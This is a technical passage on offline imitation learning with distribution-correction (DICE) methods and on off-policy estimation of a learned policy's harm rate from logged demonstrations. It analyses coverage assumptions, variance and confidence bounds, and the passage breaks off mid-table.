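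*DICE* (distribution correction estimation) methods try to get the same information from a log. They calculate how often a policy would visit each logged state-action pair, weight the pairs accordingly, and clone the actions. Most use a small set of demonstrations and a larger set of *unlabelled* episodes of unknown quality, which show where various actions lead. The larger dataset, with distribution $d_U$, usually includes the demonstrations.

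### From a log to a policy

GAIL searches over policies. DICE methods search over occupancy measures instead, but only over those that some policy could produce. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching*, express this condition as an equation, the *Bellman flow constraint*:

$$d(s)=(1-\gamma)\,p_0(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{(\tilde s,\tilde a)\sim d}\bigl[T(s\mid\tilde s,\tilde a)\bigr]\quad\text{for every } s$$

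Here $d(s)$ is the sum of $d(s,a)$ over all actions, $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states, and $T$ gives the probability of each transition. The average is over pairs $(\tilde s,\tilde a)$ drawn from $d$.

In the simplest version, the task is to minimise $\mathrm{KL}(d\,\|\,d_E)$ subject to this constraint. Nobody has samples from $d$, so the method writes it as a reweighting of the log, $d=w\,d_U$. Averages under $d$ then become weighted averages over logged pairs. A Lagrange multiplier $\nu(s)$ for each state takes the place of the constraint, which gives

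$$\max_{w\ge0}\ \min_{\nu}\ (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[\nu(s)]+\mathbb{E}_{d_U}\bigl[w\,(e_\nu-\log w)\bigr]$$

$$e_\nu(s,a)=\log\frac{d_E(s,a)}{d_U(s,a)}+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')]-\nu(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The problem is convex, so under mild conditions the order of the maximum and minimum does not matter. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives $w=\exp(e_\nu-1)$, and substituting this back leaves a single minimisation:

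$$\min_\nu\ (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[\nu(s)]+\mathbb{E}_{d_U}\bigl[\exp(e_\nu-1)\bigr]$$

The log is enough to estimate every term. A classifier estimates $d_E/d_U$, with the errors described earlier, and the logged next state replaces the average over $s'$. A neural network represents $\nu$, which acts as a value function and is high for states from which the policy can go on to behave like the demonstrator. An action that leads back to such states can therefore get a high weight even if the demonstrator rarely took it. The last step is to clone with these weights by minimising $-\mathbb{E}_{d_U}[w\log\pi(a\mid s)]$.

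ValueDICE (Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson, 2020) brought this approach to imitation learning, but still trained two networks against each other. DemoDICE (Kim and colleagues, 2022) added the unlabelled dataset and used a closed-form solution for $w$, which removed the adversarial training. SMODICE (Ma and colleagues, 2022) matches states alone, so it can use demonstrations that do not record actions, such as videos.

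### How far to depart from the dataset

DemoDICE also adds a penalty, $\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(d\,\|\,d_U)$, to keep the learner near behaviour that is well represented in the dataset. This pulls the learner towards all the behaviour in the dataset, including bad behaviour.

To see how much this matters, suppose the engineer in the running example adds 9,000 episodes from careless drivers, who enter $B$ in 1 episode in 100, to the demonstrator's 1,000. About 0.9% of the pooled episodes then enter $B$. If the learner can choose freely among whole episodes, the flow constraint has no effect and DemoDICE's exact solution is

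$$d\ \propto\ d_E^{\,1/(1+\alpha)}\,d_U^{\,\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, the learner enters $B$ with probability 0.00015, compared with the demonstrator's 0.0001. With $\alpha=1$, the probability is 0.00095, nearly ten times the demonstrator's.

Yu and colleagues' method, RelaxDICE, reduces this problem by changing the shape of the penalty, which is zero while $d/d_U$ stays below a chosen limit $\beta$ and rises only beyond that. In the example, the demonstrator's own ratio to the pooled data never exceeds 1.01, so with $\beta=2$ the learner can match the demonstrator exactly. Across 22 simulated control tasks with poor supplementary data, RelaxDICE beat the strongest earlier method's task performance by more than 30% on average, but these results don't measure harm.

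### Where coverage enters

The weight $w=d/d_U$ is undefined where the dataset has no probability. Every average in the objective runs over logged pairs or starting states, so the optimiser cannot represent, penalise or score behaviour anywhere else. Yu and colleagues make the standard assumption that a constant bounds the ratio of the best policy's occupancy measure to the dataset's. This is the coverage condition from the previous section, and it does not limit where a badly trained learner might go.

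If the engineer in the running example has only the demonstrator's 1,000 episodes, the log probably contains no visit to $B$. Any solution the optimiser finds will then have $d(B)=0$, regardless of how often the cloned policy visits $B$ when it runs. The zero comes from the data, so the engineer would be wrong to treat it as a safety estimate.

Adding the 9,000 careless episodes changes this, because about 90 of them enter $B$. The classifier can now learn that such episodes are typical of the unlabelled data and not of the demonstrator, and the optimiser can give them little weight. Records of bad driving can therefore make an offline method safer, provided the method can distinguish them from good driving.

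The flow constraint gives some protection even without such records. If a logged action leads to a state from which the log contains no further actions, probability would flow into that state with no way to continue, so an exact solution has to give the action zero weight. In practice, a neural network extrapolates the value $\nu$ of the unfamiliar state and may make it look attractive. The constraint also cannot account for transitions missing from the log. If braking late causes a crash once in 10,000 times and the log has only safe outcomes, late braking will look harmless.

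### When the dataset misses the demonstrator

The ratio $d_E/d_U$ inside $e_\nu$ also requires the unlabelled data to cover the regions the demonstrator visits. Cai, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Seeing Differently, Acting Similarly*, compared twenty demonstration episodes with twenty from an imperfect policy on two simulated walking tasks. In both tasks, the imperfect policy never explored some regions the demonstrator visited often. The ratio is infinite in those regions, and no reweighting of the policy's data can correct for this.

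Qu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings*, base a general criticism of DICE methods on this. When the offline data cover the demonstrator's behaviour poorly, the ratios become ill-conditioned, meaning that small changes in the data produce large changes in the estimates. The ratio is close to zero over most of the dataset, so a nearly competent episode and a hopeless one look equally bad.

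Their alternative replaces the ratio with a distance. They train a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from corrupted data, on short segments of the offline episodes. Part of this network turns any segment into a vector $z$, called an *embedding*. Each state in the dataset then earns a reward based on how close its segment lies to the nearest $m$ segments of a single demonstration:

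$$r=-\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\log\left(1+\frac{\lVert z-z_E^{k}\rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale. An ordinary offline reinforcement-learning algorithm, ReBRAC, trains a policy on these rewards. The reward falls gradually with distance, so it still ranks episodes when none of them resembles the demonstration closely.

In the paper's hardest test, half the offline data came from a mediocre policy and half from random actions, with no expert episodes. The table compares the paper's method with the best of four occupancy-matching methods on each task. Higher scores are better.

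| Task | Best occupancy-matching method | Embedding reward | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 58.7 | 65.3 | 111.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 16.5 | 44.2 | 88.8 |
| Walker2d | 78.9 | 79.1 | 106.9 |
| Ant | 98.7 | 106.3 | 130.8 |

The gain is large on one task, moderate on two and negligible on the other. Some of it probably comes from ReBRAC rather than the embedding. In a related test using only the mediocre policy's data, Qu and colleagues also ran ReBRAC with a constant reward, which contains no information about the demonstrator. This version scored 76.4 on Walker2d, above all four occupancy-matching methods, and the embedding reward raised the score to 84.6.

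The method did badly on some manipulation tasks. On one dataset of a robot hand opening a door, it scored 11, while the best occupancy-matching method scored 101. Qu and colleagues suggest that the embedding may reflect the stage of the task more than whether the attempt succeeds, so that a failed attempt to turn the handle looks much like a successful one. That would be a serious weakness in a safety measure, because a near miss and a collision are also similar until the last moment.

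None of these tests measured harm. The method also computes rewards only for states in the offline dataset, so it helps when the data lack expert behaviour but provides no information about unrecorded dangerous states.

### Reweighting towards the worst case

A log can also contain the right states in the wrong proportions. For example, a sensor may record more often in some places than in others, or fail in hot weather. The recorded actions are still the demonstrator's, but the log's distribution $d_D$ no longer equals $d_E$, so matching $d_D$ also means matching the biases of the recording process.

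Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, address this problem with a method called DrilDICE. (The paper first appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2024.) Since nobody knows the correct proportions, they train the learner for the worst plausible ones:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_{d}\ \mathbb{E}_{d}[C_\pi(s)]-\alpha\,D_f(d\,\|\,d_D)$$

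where $C_\pi(s)$ is the learner's error at state $s$ and $d$ must satisfy the flow constraint. Without that constraint and the penalty, the worst case would put all its weight on the single state where the learner errs most. With them, an imaginary opponent can emphasise the learner's mistakes only in proportions that some policy could actually produce, and that stay fairly close to the log. The dual works as before, with $C_\pi$ in place of the log ratio, and training alternates between updating the weights and the policy.

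In one test of DrilDICE on a small grid of four rooms, the share of data from a rarely visited room was raised from 8.9% to 40%. On a scale where the expert scores 100, the worst quarter of episodes averaged 55 under behavioural cloning and 80 under DrilDICE. On simulated robots with rebalanced data, DrilDICE had the highest average score in 17 of 18 settings. A version of the worst-case approach without the flow constraint did worse in all 18, which suggests that excluding impossible distributions matters.

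DrilDICE does little to make up for nearly absent data. When the HalfCheetah data came mostly from late in each episode, cloning scored 2.4 and DrilDICE 5.7, compared with 73 and 77 when the data came mostly from the beginning. Seo and colleagues define the worst case by reweighting logged states, so it cannot include a dangerous state that is missing from the log. That worst case is also measured by imitation error, which may be small in a state where a single mistake is fatal.

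### Separate demonstrations of safety and performance

So far one demonstrator has had to be both safe and competent. Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, ask for two sets of demonstrations instead. The *safe* set shows acceptable behaviour that may be slow or clumsy, and the *performant* set shows effective behaviour that may be dangerous. Their method, also called DexDICE, imitates the second within limits set by the first:

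$$\min_d\ \mathrm{KL}(d\,\|\,d_P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{supp}(d)\subseteq\mathrm{supp}(d_S)$$

along with the flow constraint, where $d_P$ and $d_S$ are the distributions of the performant and safe demonstrations. The *support constraint* determines which state-action pairs the learner may visit but not how often. If the safe demonstrator crossed a room by the short route once in twenty attempts, the learner may take it every time.

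The support constraint adds one term to the DICE derivation. Each logged pair gets the weight

$$w=\exp\left(\log\frac{d_P}{d_U}+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nu(s')]-\nu(s)+\lambda\,\mathbb{1}_S-1\right)$$

where $\mathbb{1}_S$ is 1 inside the safe support and 0 outside, and $\lambda$ is the multiplier for the new constraint. Being inside the support multiplies a pair's weight by $e^\lambda$. For any finite $\lambda$, pairs outside it still keep some weight. At $\lambda=5$, the starting value in the robot experiment described below, the factor is about 148.

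The method also estimates which pairs belong to the safe support. It trains a classifier to distinguish safe demonstrations from unlabelled data, scores every safe pair, and sets a threshold so that about a fraction $\kappa$ of the safe pairs falls below it. It then treats any pair that scores below the threshold as outside the support. With $\kappa=0.01$, the method excludes about 1% of the known safe pairs to keep unsafe ones out. A larger $\kappa$ makes the permitted region smaller.

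### What the zero-visit theorem assumes

Seo and colleagues prove a strong safety result for this construction, their Theorem 3. Let $N$ be the pairs that the unlabelled data can contain but the safe demonstrator never visits. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the data, the ideal policy has $d_\pi(N)=0$. The theorem requires all of the following:

- **Safe demonstrations.** No pair in the support of $d_S$ is unsafe. Without this assumption, the theorem shows only that the learner stays where the safe demonstrator goes.
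- **Independent samples.** The pairs used to set the threshold are independent draws from $d_S$.
- **An accurate classifier.** With probability at least $1-\delta/2$, the classifier's score differs from the ideal score $d_S/(d_S+d_U)$ by at most $\varepsilon$ at every state-action pair.
- **Coverage.** The learner's occupancy measure is at most a constant times $d_U$, so the learner never leaves the support of the unlabelled data.
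- **A margin.** Apart from safe pairs with very low density, every safe pair has an ideal score of at least $\mu$, and $\mu>2\varepsilon$.
- **A large enough threshold.** If $\kappa_0$ is the probability under $d_S$ of pairs with an ideal score of $\mu$ or less, and $n$ is the number of safe pairs, then $\kappa>\kappa_0+\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$.
- **An obedient policy.** The policy only ever visits pairs that the classifier accepts.

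The proof uses the fact that the ideal score is exactly zero on $N$, so an accurate classifier gives every pair there a score of at most $\varepsilon$. The margin and the condition on $\kappa$ put the threshold above $\varepsilon$, so the classifier rejects all of $N$. The coverage assumption handles everything outside both datasets by assuming that the learner never goes there. But when dangerous states are missing from the log, the most important risk is that the learner does go there.

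The assumption about the demonstrations is just as demanding. The running example's demonstrator enters $B$ once in 10,000 episodes, so $B$ lies in its support and the theorem gives no guarantee against harm. A demonstrator that never enters $B$ would satisfy the assumption, but 1,000 episodes without an entry only show that the entry rate is probably below 0.003. The method may still work where the theorem does not apply. In the pooled data from the running example, episodes that enter $B$ have the lowest ratio $d_S/d_U$, and they make up far less than 1% of the safe demonstrations. With $\kappa=0.01$, a good classifier would reject them.

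The condition on $\kappa$ sets a minimum amount of data. For $\kappa=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, it requires more than 18,444 independent safe pairs, even if $\kappa_0$ is zero. The benchmark experiments used that $\kappa$ with ten safe demonstrations, which would have to average more than 1,844 steps each to supply that many pairs. Consecutive steps in an episode are also far from independent.

Evidence on the classifier is mixed. Seo and colleagues measured how often it ranks a safe example above an unsafe one, and the results ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 across eleven tasks. It beat four other ways of estimating support on eight of those tasks. If the theorem's conditions held at $\kappa=0.01$, the value would be at least about 0.99. The labels in this test may not match the theorem's regions exactly, but 0.64 is far below 0.99.

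The deployed policy does not meet the last condition. Weighted cloning trains a policy that draws each action from a normal distribution, which gives every action nonzero probability density, so the theorem does not cover it, as the paper acknowledges. The share of steps outside the estimated safe support averaged 14.9% across six tasks, ranging from 3.3% on Walker2d to 38.2% on HalfCheetah.

Seo and colleagues also tried a filter that adjusts each proposed action until the classifier accepts it. This reduced the average to 0.9% and the average cost from 0.45 to 0.36 of the permitted limit, while the normalised return fell from 0.65 to 0.62. A filter cannot eliminate the problem, because the learner may reach a state where the classifier accepts no action.

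### Results on the benchmark and a robot

The experiments tested DexDICE on 38 simulated tasks, each with ten safe and ten performant demonstrations. In the theorem, any positive cost is unsafe, but in the experiments a demonstration counted as safe if its total cost stayed below a limit of 20, 40 or 80, depending on the task. A trained policy met the limit if its average cost was below it.

The comparison includes two versions of DemoDICE adapted to this setting. Both minimise $\mathrm{KL}(d\,\|\,d_P)+0.1\,\mathrm{KL}(d\,\|\,d_S)$, which penalises departures from the safe demonstrator's distribution. DemoDICE-S reweights only the safe demonstrations, while DemoDICE-U reweights the whole unlabelled dataset. In each table cell, the first number is how many tasks met the cost limit and the second is the average normalised return.

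| Task group | Cloning performant demonstrations | DemoDICE-U | DemoDICE-S | DexDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gymnasium (21 tasks) | 3; 0.46 | 10; 0.47 | 18; 0.27 | 17; 0.37 |
| Bullet Safety Gym (8 tasks) | 1; 0.57 | 2; 0.63 | 5; 0.46 | 7; 0.59 |
| MetaDrive, a driving simulator (9 tasks) | 1; 0.76 | 0; 0.71 | 9; 0.33 | 7; 0.50 |
| Tasks within the limit (of 38) | 5 | 12 | 32 | 31 |

DexDICE met the limit on 31 tasks. On 19 of those, it had the highest return of the methods that met the limit, counting ties. DemoDICE-S met the limit on 32 tasks but was best on only 9. In Safety Gymnasium and MetaDrive, DemoDICE-S met the limit on more tasks than DexDICE but had lower average returns. These results show that DexDICE balances cost and return better, but not that it is safer.

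The choice of $\kappa$ can determine whether a policy meets a task's cost limit. On one of the harder driving tasks, the fixed value of 0.01 gave an average cost of 1.76 times the limit, while the best value in hindsight gave 0.85 times the limit. Choosing that value required running policies and measuring their cost, which an offline method is supposed to avoid.

Explicit cost information helped some methods considerably. FISOR, an offline reinforcement-learning method given the true costs and rewards, met the limit on 34 tasks, though usually with lower returns. Examples of unsafe behaviour helped less reliably. SafeDICE, which learns from demonstrations of what to avoid, exceeded the limit on 20 tasks. Seo and colleagues attribute this to gaps in its unsafe examples.

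They also trained a wheeled robot to cross an arena with two obstacles. One operator recorded 114 episodes by joystick, including ten fast runs and ten cautious ones. DexDICE reached the goal in all ten trials and never came within 0.65 metres of an obstacle. Cloning the cautious runs succeeded in eight trials, took more than twice as long, and was too close to an obstacle 3.8% of the time. DemoDICE-U also succeeded in eight trials and was too close 0.7% of the time; its two failures were timeouts.

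This is encouraging for a policy trained offline on human data, but ten runs without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of up to 26% per run at 95% confidence. Seo and colleagues also checked the policies in a simulator before running them on the robot, and used $\kappa=0.2$ instead of the benchmark's 0.01.

### Divergence penalties or support constraints

Advocates of support constraints argue that a divergence penalty makes the learner copy the safe demonstrator's habits as well as its caution. Seo and colleagues isolated this effect in a small gridworld where they could compute every solution exactly. As the safe demonstrator became less competent, learners with a divergence penalty became less effective, while those with a support constraint kept high returns and low costs.

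In theory, however, the penalty is at least as strict about where the learner may go, because this direction of KL already excludes anything the safe demonstrator never does. The two versions of DemoDICE show that this strictness can have little effect in practice. They have the same objective and penalty strength, but DemoDICE-S met the cost limit on 32 tasks and DemoDICE-U on 12. DemoDICE-S clones only actions from safe demonstrations, whereas DemoDICE-U relies on an estimated ratio, which is always finite, to keep unsafe actions out. Restricting the training data seems to have mattered more for keeping costs down than the formal objective did.

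The two approaches also differ when the safe demonstrations contain some harm. Suppose the safe demonstrator enters $B$ in 1 episode in 10,000, a performant demonstrator does so in 1 in 20, and the learner again chooses among whole episodes. The table gives the exact solution under each rule.

| Rule | Learner's probability of entering $B$ |
|---|---|
| Support constraint, classifier rejects $B$ | 0 |
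| Support constraint, classifier accepts $B$ | 0.05 |
| KL penalty towards $d_S$, $\alpha=0.1$ | 0.029 |
| KL penalty towards $d_S$, $\alpha=1$ | 0.0023 |
| Ratio cap, $d/d_S\le 10$ | 0.001 |

A support constraint either excludes $B$ completely or places no limit on how often the learner enters it, depending on a single classification. A strong enough penalty limits the damage, but a stronger penalty also reduces performance more. A cap of 10 on $d/d_S$ allows the learner to use efficient behaviour up to ten times as often as the safe demonstrator did, while keeping harm within ten times the demonstrator's rate. RelaxDICE's penalty approximates such a cap, but Yu and colleagues apply it to the unlabelled data, where a cap of 10 would allow the learner to enter $B$ far more often. Applying it to the safe demonstrations would be a sensible choice for an engineer who trusts them but cannot show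 that they are free of harm.

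## Variance when harm is estimated from logged data

Off-policy evaluation uses importance weights to estimate a learner's harm rate from the demonstrator's log. Where overlap holds, the estimate is correct on average over many logs. But the engineer has only one log, and for rare harms the estimate from it is usually far from the truth.

### The estimate and its variance

Let $h(\tau)$ be 1 if the episode $\tau$ enters the unsafe set $B$ and 0 otherwise. The estimate from $n$ logged episodes is

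$$\hat H=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}W(\tau_i)\,h(\tau_i),\qquad W(\tau)=\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_E(\tau)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_E(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where $p_\pi$ and $p_E$ are the learner's and the demonstrator's distributions over episodes. The environment's transition probabilities cancel, so the engineer need not know them. The engineer does need the demonstrator's probability for each logged action. Some automated systems record these probabilities as they act, but a human driver does not, so a model has to estimate them, and its errors multiply over the episode.

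The variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat H)=\frac1n\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{E}[W^2h]-d_\pi(B)^2\Bigr)\le\frac{1+\chi^2}{n}$$

where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions over episodes, with the demonstrator's in the denominator. The inequality holds because $h$ never exceeds 1 and the demonstrator's average of $W^2$ is exactly $1+\chi^2$. If $h$ were 1 for every episode, the variance would be exactly $\chi^2/n$, as Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, shows.

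Importance weights can have infinite variance even when both policies give every action positive density. For two normal distributions, *Sample complexity of variance-reduced policy gradient* (2026) gives the condition that the target's variance must be less than twice the sampler's for the weights to have finite variance. A learner whose steering noise has 1.5 times the demonstrator's standard deviation has 2.25 times its variance, so the learner's weights have infinite variance.

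In the running example, $W$ is 100 on $B$ and the demonstrator enters $B$ with probability 0.0001, so $\mathbb{E}_E[W^2h]=1$. With 1,000 episodes, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.032, roughly three times the true harm rate of 0.01. Each logged visit to $B$ adds 0.1 to the estimate. With probability 0.90, the log contains no visits and the estimate is zero. Otherwise the estimate is at least 0.1, so no log of this size can produce an estimate close to 0.01.

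If the log contains no visits, every term in the sum is zero, so the usual standard error is also zero and doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, caution against judging accuracy by the sample variance for this kind of reason. Reducing the true standard deviation to 0.001 would take about a million demonstrator episodes, compared with about 9,900 episodes of running the learner itself.

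### The curse of horizon

The running example treats each episode as a single choice, but a real episode has many steps, and its weight is the product of the ratios at each step. Suppose the demonstrator turns left or right with equal probability at each step, while the learner turns left 61% of the time. The average squared ratio is about 1.05 per step. If the steps are independent, the average squared weight after 100 steps is $1.05^{100}$, or about 131. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 1,000 logged episodes are about as informative as 8 episodes from the learner.

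Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) called this exponential growth the "curse of horizon" in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* works through a case in which the variance is 2.8 for 4 steps, 256 for 16 and 5.8 billion for 64. Estimates of the same variances from 100,000 simulated episodes were lower for 64 steps than for 32, although the true variance is higher, because nearly all the variance comes from episodes so rare that none appeared in the simulation.

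Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, bound the error by a constant multiple of $\sqrt{C^T/n}$ when no action is more than $C$ times as likely under the learner as under the demonstrator. $C^T$ stays small if $C$ is about $1+1/T$, but over 100 steps this lets the learner raise the probability of any action by at most about 1%.

Experiments show similar failures. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) tested importance weighting on simulated robots with 1,000-step episodes, using data in which 90% of the actions came from the target policy and the rest were random. The estimates either vanished or had extremely high variance. In *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026), the weights often became too large for the computer to represent. The same problem arises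 in language models because a response is a long sequence of token choices. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) notes that, in training these models, small shifts in the probability of each token can leave a few responses dominating an update. An average squared ratio of 1.005 per token compounds to about 147 over 1,000 tokens.

A common improvement is to weight the harm at each step only by the ratios up to that step. This reduces the variance of estimates of harm early in an episode but does little for harm near the end.

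### How many episodes are enough

Variance can exaggerate the problem, because a few extremely rare episodes may account for most of it while the estimate is usually accurate. Chatterjee and Diaconis therefore ask how many samples make the error small with high probability. Let $L=\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi\|p_E)$. Their first theorem says that if $n=e^{L+t}$, then for any quantity $f$

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\hat f-\mathbb{E}_\pi[f]\bigr|\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\pi[f^2]}\,\Bigl(e^{-t/4}+2\sqrt{\Pr\nolimits_\pi(\log W>L+t/2)}\Bigr)$$

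where $\hat f$ is the importance-weighted estimate. Conversely, if $n=e^{L-t}$ and $\log W$ usually stays close to its average $L$, the method probably fails even to estimate the constant 1. So about $e^L$ samples are necessary and sufficient, give or take a factor that depends on how much $\log W$ varies.

This is less demanding than the variance, but it does not remove the curse of horizon. In the left-right example, $L$ grows by about 0.025 nats per step, so after 100 steps $e^L$ is about 12, while the average squared weight is 131. After 500 steps, the figures are about 300,000 and 39 billion.

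In the running example, $L$ is only 0.036 nats, which gives a required sample size of about 1. The theorem is correct, but it concerns *absolute* error, and an estimate of zero is within 0.01 of the truth. For a rare event, what matters is whether the estimate is close to the true rate as a proportion of that rate. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this takes about $e^{L_B}$ samples, where $L_B$ is the KL divergence to $p_E$ from the learner's distribution *conditioned on entering $B$*. It splits into two parts:

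$$e^{L_B}=\frac{1}{d_E(B)}\;e^{\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi(\cdot\mid B)\,\|\,p_E(\cdot\mid B))}$$

In the running example, the learner and demonstrator behave alike inside $B$, so the second factor is 1 and the requirement is about 10,000 episodes. If they differed by 2 nats inside $B$, it would be about 74,000. The formula depends on the demonstrator's harm rate, not the learner's, so a demonstrator who causes harm a tenth as often requires a log ten times as long. Even 10,000 episodes is only the minimum for useful estimates, since a log of that size has a 37% chance of containing no visit to $B$.

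Sanz-Alonso derives similar necessary sample sizes from other f-divergences. Total variation is of little use here because it never exceeds 1, so it cannot show that a very large sample is necessary.

### Which way the error points

Missing support makes a learner look safer than it is. For single decisions, according to Tamano, the estimate falls short by exactly the learner's probability of taking unsupported actions multiplied by the average outcome of those actions. The same calculation works for whole episodes.

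Suppose 5% of the learner's episodes are of a kind the demonstrator never produces, and all of them are harmful. An estimate of harm from the demonstrator's logs then omits 0.05 from the learner's harm rate, which makes the learner look safer than it is. The same kind of omission in an estimate of non-negative reward would make the learner look worse, so the engineer would be more likely to hold it back. Much of the research on off-policy evaluation concerns rewards, where missing support can look like a cautious error. The error is dangerous when the estimate is of harm, or of rewards written as penalties, with 0 for a safe step and −1 for a crash.

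An engineer can reverse the error by estimating the probability of a *safe* episode, the average of $W(1-h)$, and subtracting it from 1 to get the harm rate. In the running example, each safe episode has weight 0.9901, so a log with no visits to $B$ gives a harm rate of 0.0099, almost exactly the true rate.

But the method needs extremely accurate weights. If the estimated weights were 1% too high, the estimated harm would be zero. For long episodes, the estimate can be too noisy even when the weights are exact. With an average squared weight of 131, the average weight of 1,000 episodes has a standard deviation of 0.36, which is far too large to detect a shortfall of 0.01. Many analysts also *self-normalise*, dividing by the sum of the weights to reduce variance. The normalised weights always sum to 1, so the shortfall disappears and the estimated harm is again zero.

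### Weighting states instead of episodes

Liu and colleagues avoid the long product with *marginalised* importance sampling, which weights each logged state-action pair by $d_\pi(s,a)/d_E(s,a)$, the occupancy ratio that DICE methods use. In their example, the states form a circle. The demonstrator usually moves clockwise, and the learner usually moves anticlockwise with the same probability. Both visit every state equally often, so each weight is just the ratio of their probabilities for the current action. If that shared probability is 0.6, the average squared weight is about 1.17 for any episode length, compared with about 5 million for weights on whole 100-step episodes.

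The engineer has to estimate the state part of the ratio, $w(s)=d_\pi(s)/d_E(s)$. In the undiscounted case, Liu and colleagues use the fact that the correct $w$ balances at every state $s'$:

$$w(s')=\mathbb{E}\!\left[w(s)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_E(a\mid s)}\;\middle|\;\text{next state}=s'\right]$$

The average is over logged steps that arrive at $s'$. Their algorithm looks for a $w$ that satisfies this equation under many test functions. The theorem assumes that the demonstrator visits every state, because the log provides no information about the balance at a state it does not contain.

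With state-level weights, the variance depends on the divergence between occupancy measures rather than between distributions over whole episodes. Jiang and Xie show that methods based on value functions gain a similar advantage, with the largest occupancy ratio replacing $C^T$ in the error bound. These methods assume that the function class can represent the algorithm's intermediate quantities. The result also measures time spent in $B$, not the share of episodes that enter it, unless the episode ends on entry or the state records earlier harm.

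The advantage depends on different histories leading to the same state. In a language model, the state is all the text so far, so only one history leads to it. The state-level ratio is therefore the product of the token ratios again. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that without the Markov property, the lowest achievable variance generally grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

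### Adding a model of harm

*Doubly robust* estimators combine importance weights with a model that predicts harm. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended them from single decisions to episodes. For a cost $c_t$ at each step, the estimate works backwards from the end of the episode:

$$\hat H_t=\hat V(s_t)+\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_E(a_t\mid s_t)}\Bigl(c_t+\hat H_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\Bigr)$$

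Here $\hat Q$ is the model's prediction of total future harm after an action, and $\hat V$ is its average over the learner's actions. The term in brackets is the model's error on the logged episode. If the model is accurate, the large ratios multiply small errors. If it predicts zero everywhere, the formula becomes ordinary step-by-step weighting.

Jiang and Li prove that the model reduces only the variance that comes from the choice of actions. Variance from randomness in the environment remains, even if the model is perfect. If a manoeuvre causes a crash 30% of the time and the model predicts exactly 0.3, each logged outcome still differs from the prediction by 0.3 or 0.7, and the weights multiply that difference.

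The estimate is called doubly robust because it is consistent if either the weights or the model is correct. Without overlap, consistency depends on the model even if the weights are correct. Tamano shows that the remaining error is then the learner's probability of taking unsupported actions times the model's average error on them. In the running example, a model trained on a log with no visits to $B$ would predict no harm anywhere, and there would be no data in the log to correct it. The doubly robust estimate would therefore be zero, like the others. A model with information from elsewhere, such as a crash simulator, could do better, but we could not use the log to check its predictions about $B$.

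The method also requires that neither the policy nor the harm model depend on the episodes used for the correction. Ordinary importance sampling has the same requirement for the policy. An imitation learner normally trains on the demonstrator's log, so the engineer has to set some demonstrations aside for evaluation. This leaves even fewer chances to observe a rare harm.

In *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, Li, Bi and Ding (2026) compared the three approaches on a small grid where the logged policy mostly stayed on the left and the target policy headed for a goal on the right. The target policy's true value was 3.016, so an estimator that always returned zero would have a mean squared error of 9.1.

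| Logged episodes | State-level weights | Step-by-step weights | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.8 | 9.7 | 11.8 |
| 200 | 8.0 | 1,661 | 7.1 |
| 500 | 5.7 | 294 | 6.9 |

Most of these estimates are little better than always estimating zero, and some are far worse. On a lunar-landing task with 5,000 logged episodes, the doubly robust estimate had less than half the squared error of state-level weighting, so neither method is always preferable.

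Their driving test is closer to the problem of harm. They estimated a safety penalty for a learned driving policy from logs of human drivers, using the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and a simulator. The step-by-step and doubly robust estimates had errors above 10 in every configuration. State-level weighting was far more stable, but quadrupling the log from 500 to 2,000 scenarios reduced its error only from 0.0403 to 0.0377. If sampling noise were the main cause, the error would have roughly halved. More likely, human drivers seldom visited the states that mattered.

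### Upper bounds on harm

A safety decision needs a bound that holds with a stated probability. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) calls finding such a bound *high-confidence off-policy evaluation*. Most of the research is on lower bounds for reward, and the equivalent for harm is an upper bound.

One common choice is the empirical Bernstein inequality, which *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) uses to decide whether a new policy is safe to try. At confidence $1-\delta$, it gives

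$$d_\pi(B)\le\hat H+\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\log(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{7b\log(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

where $\hat V$ is the sample variance of the weighted harms and $b$ is the largest value a weighted harm could take. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) argues that such bounds suit importance weights badly because the weights can have fat tails. It uses Cantelli's inequality instead, which needs a limit on $1+\chi^2$ but not on the largest weight.

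The table applies several methods to the running example when the 1,000-episode log contains no harm. The true rate is 0.01.

| Method | What the engineer must already know | 95% upper bound on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | Largest weight (100) | Above 1 |
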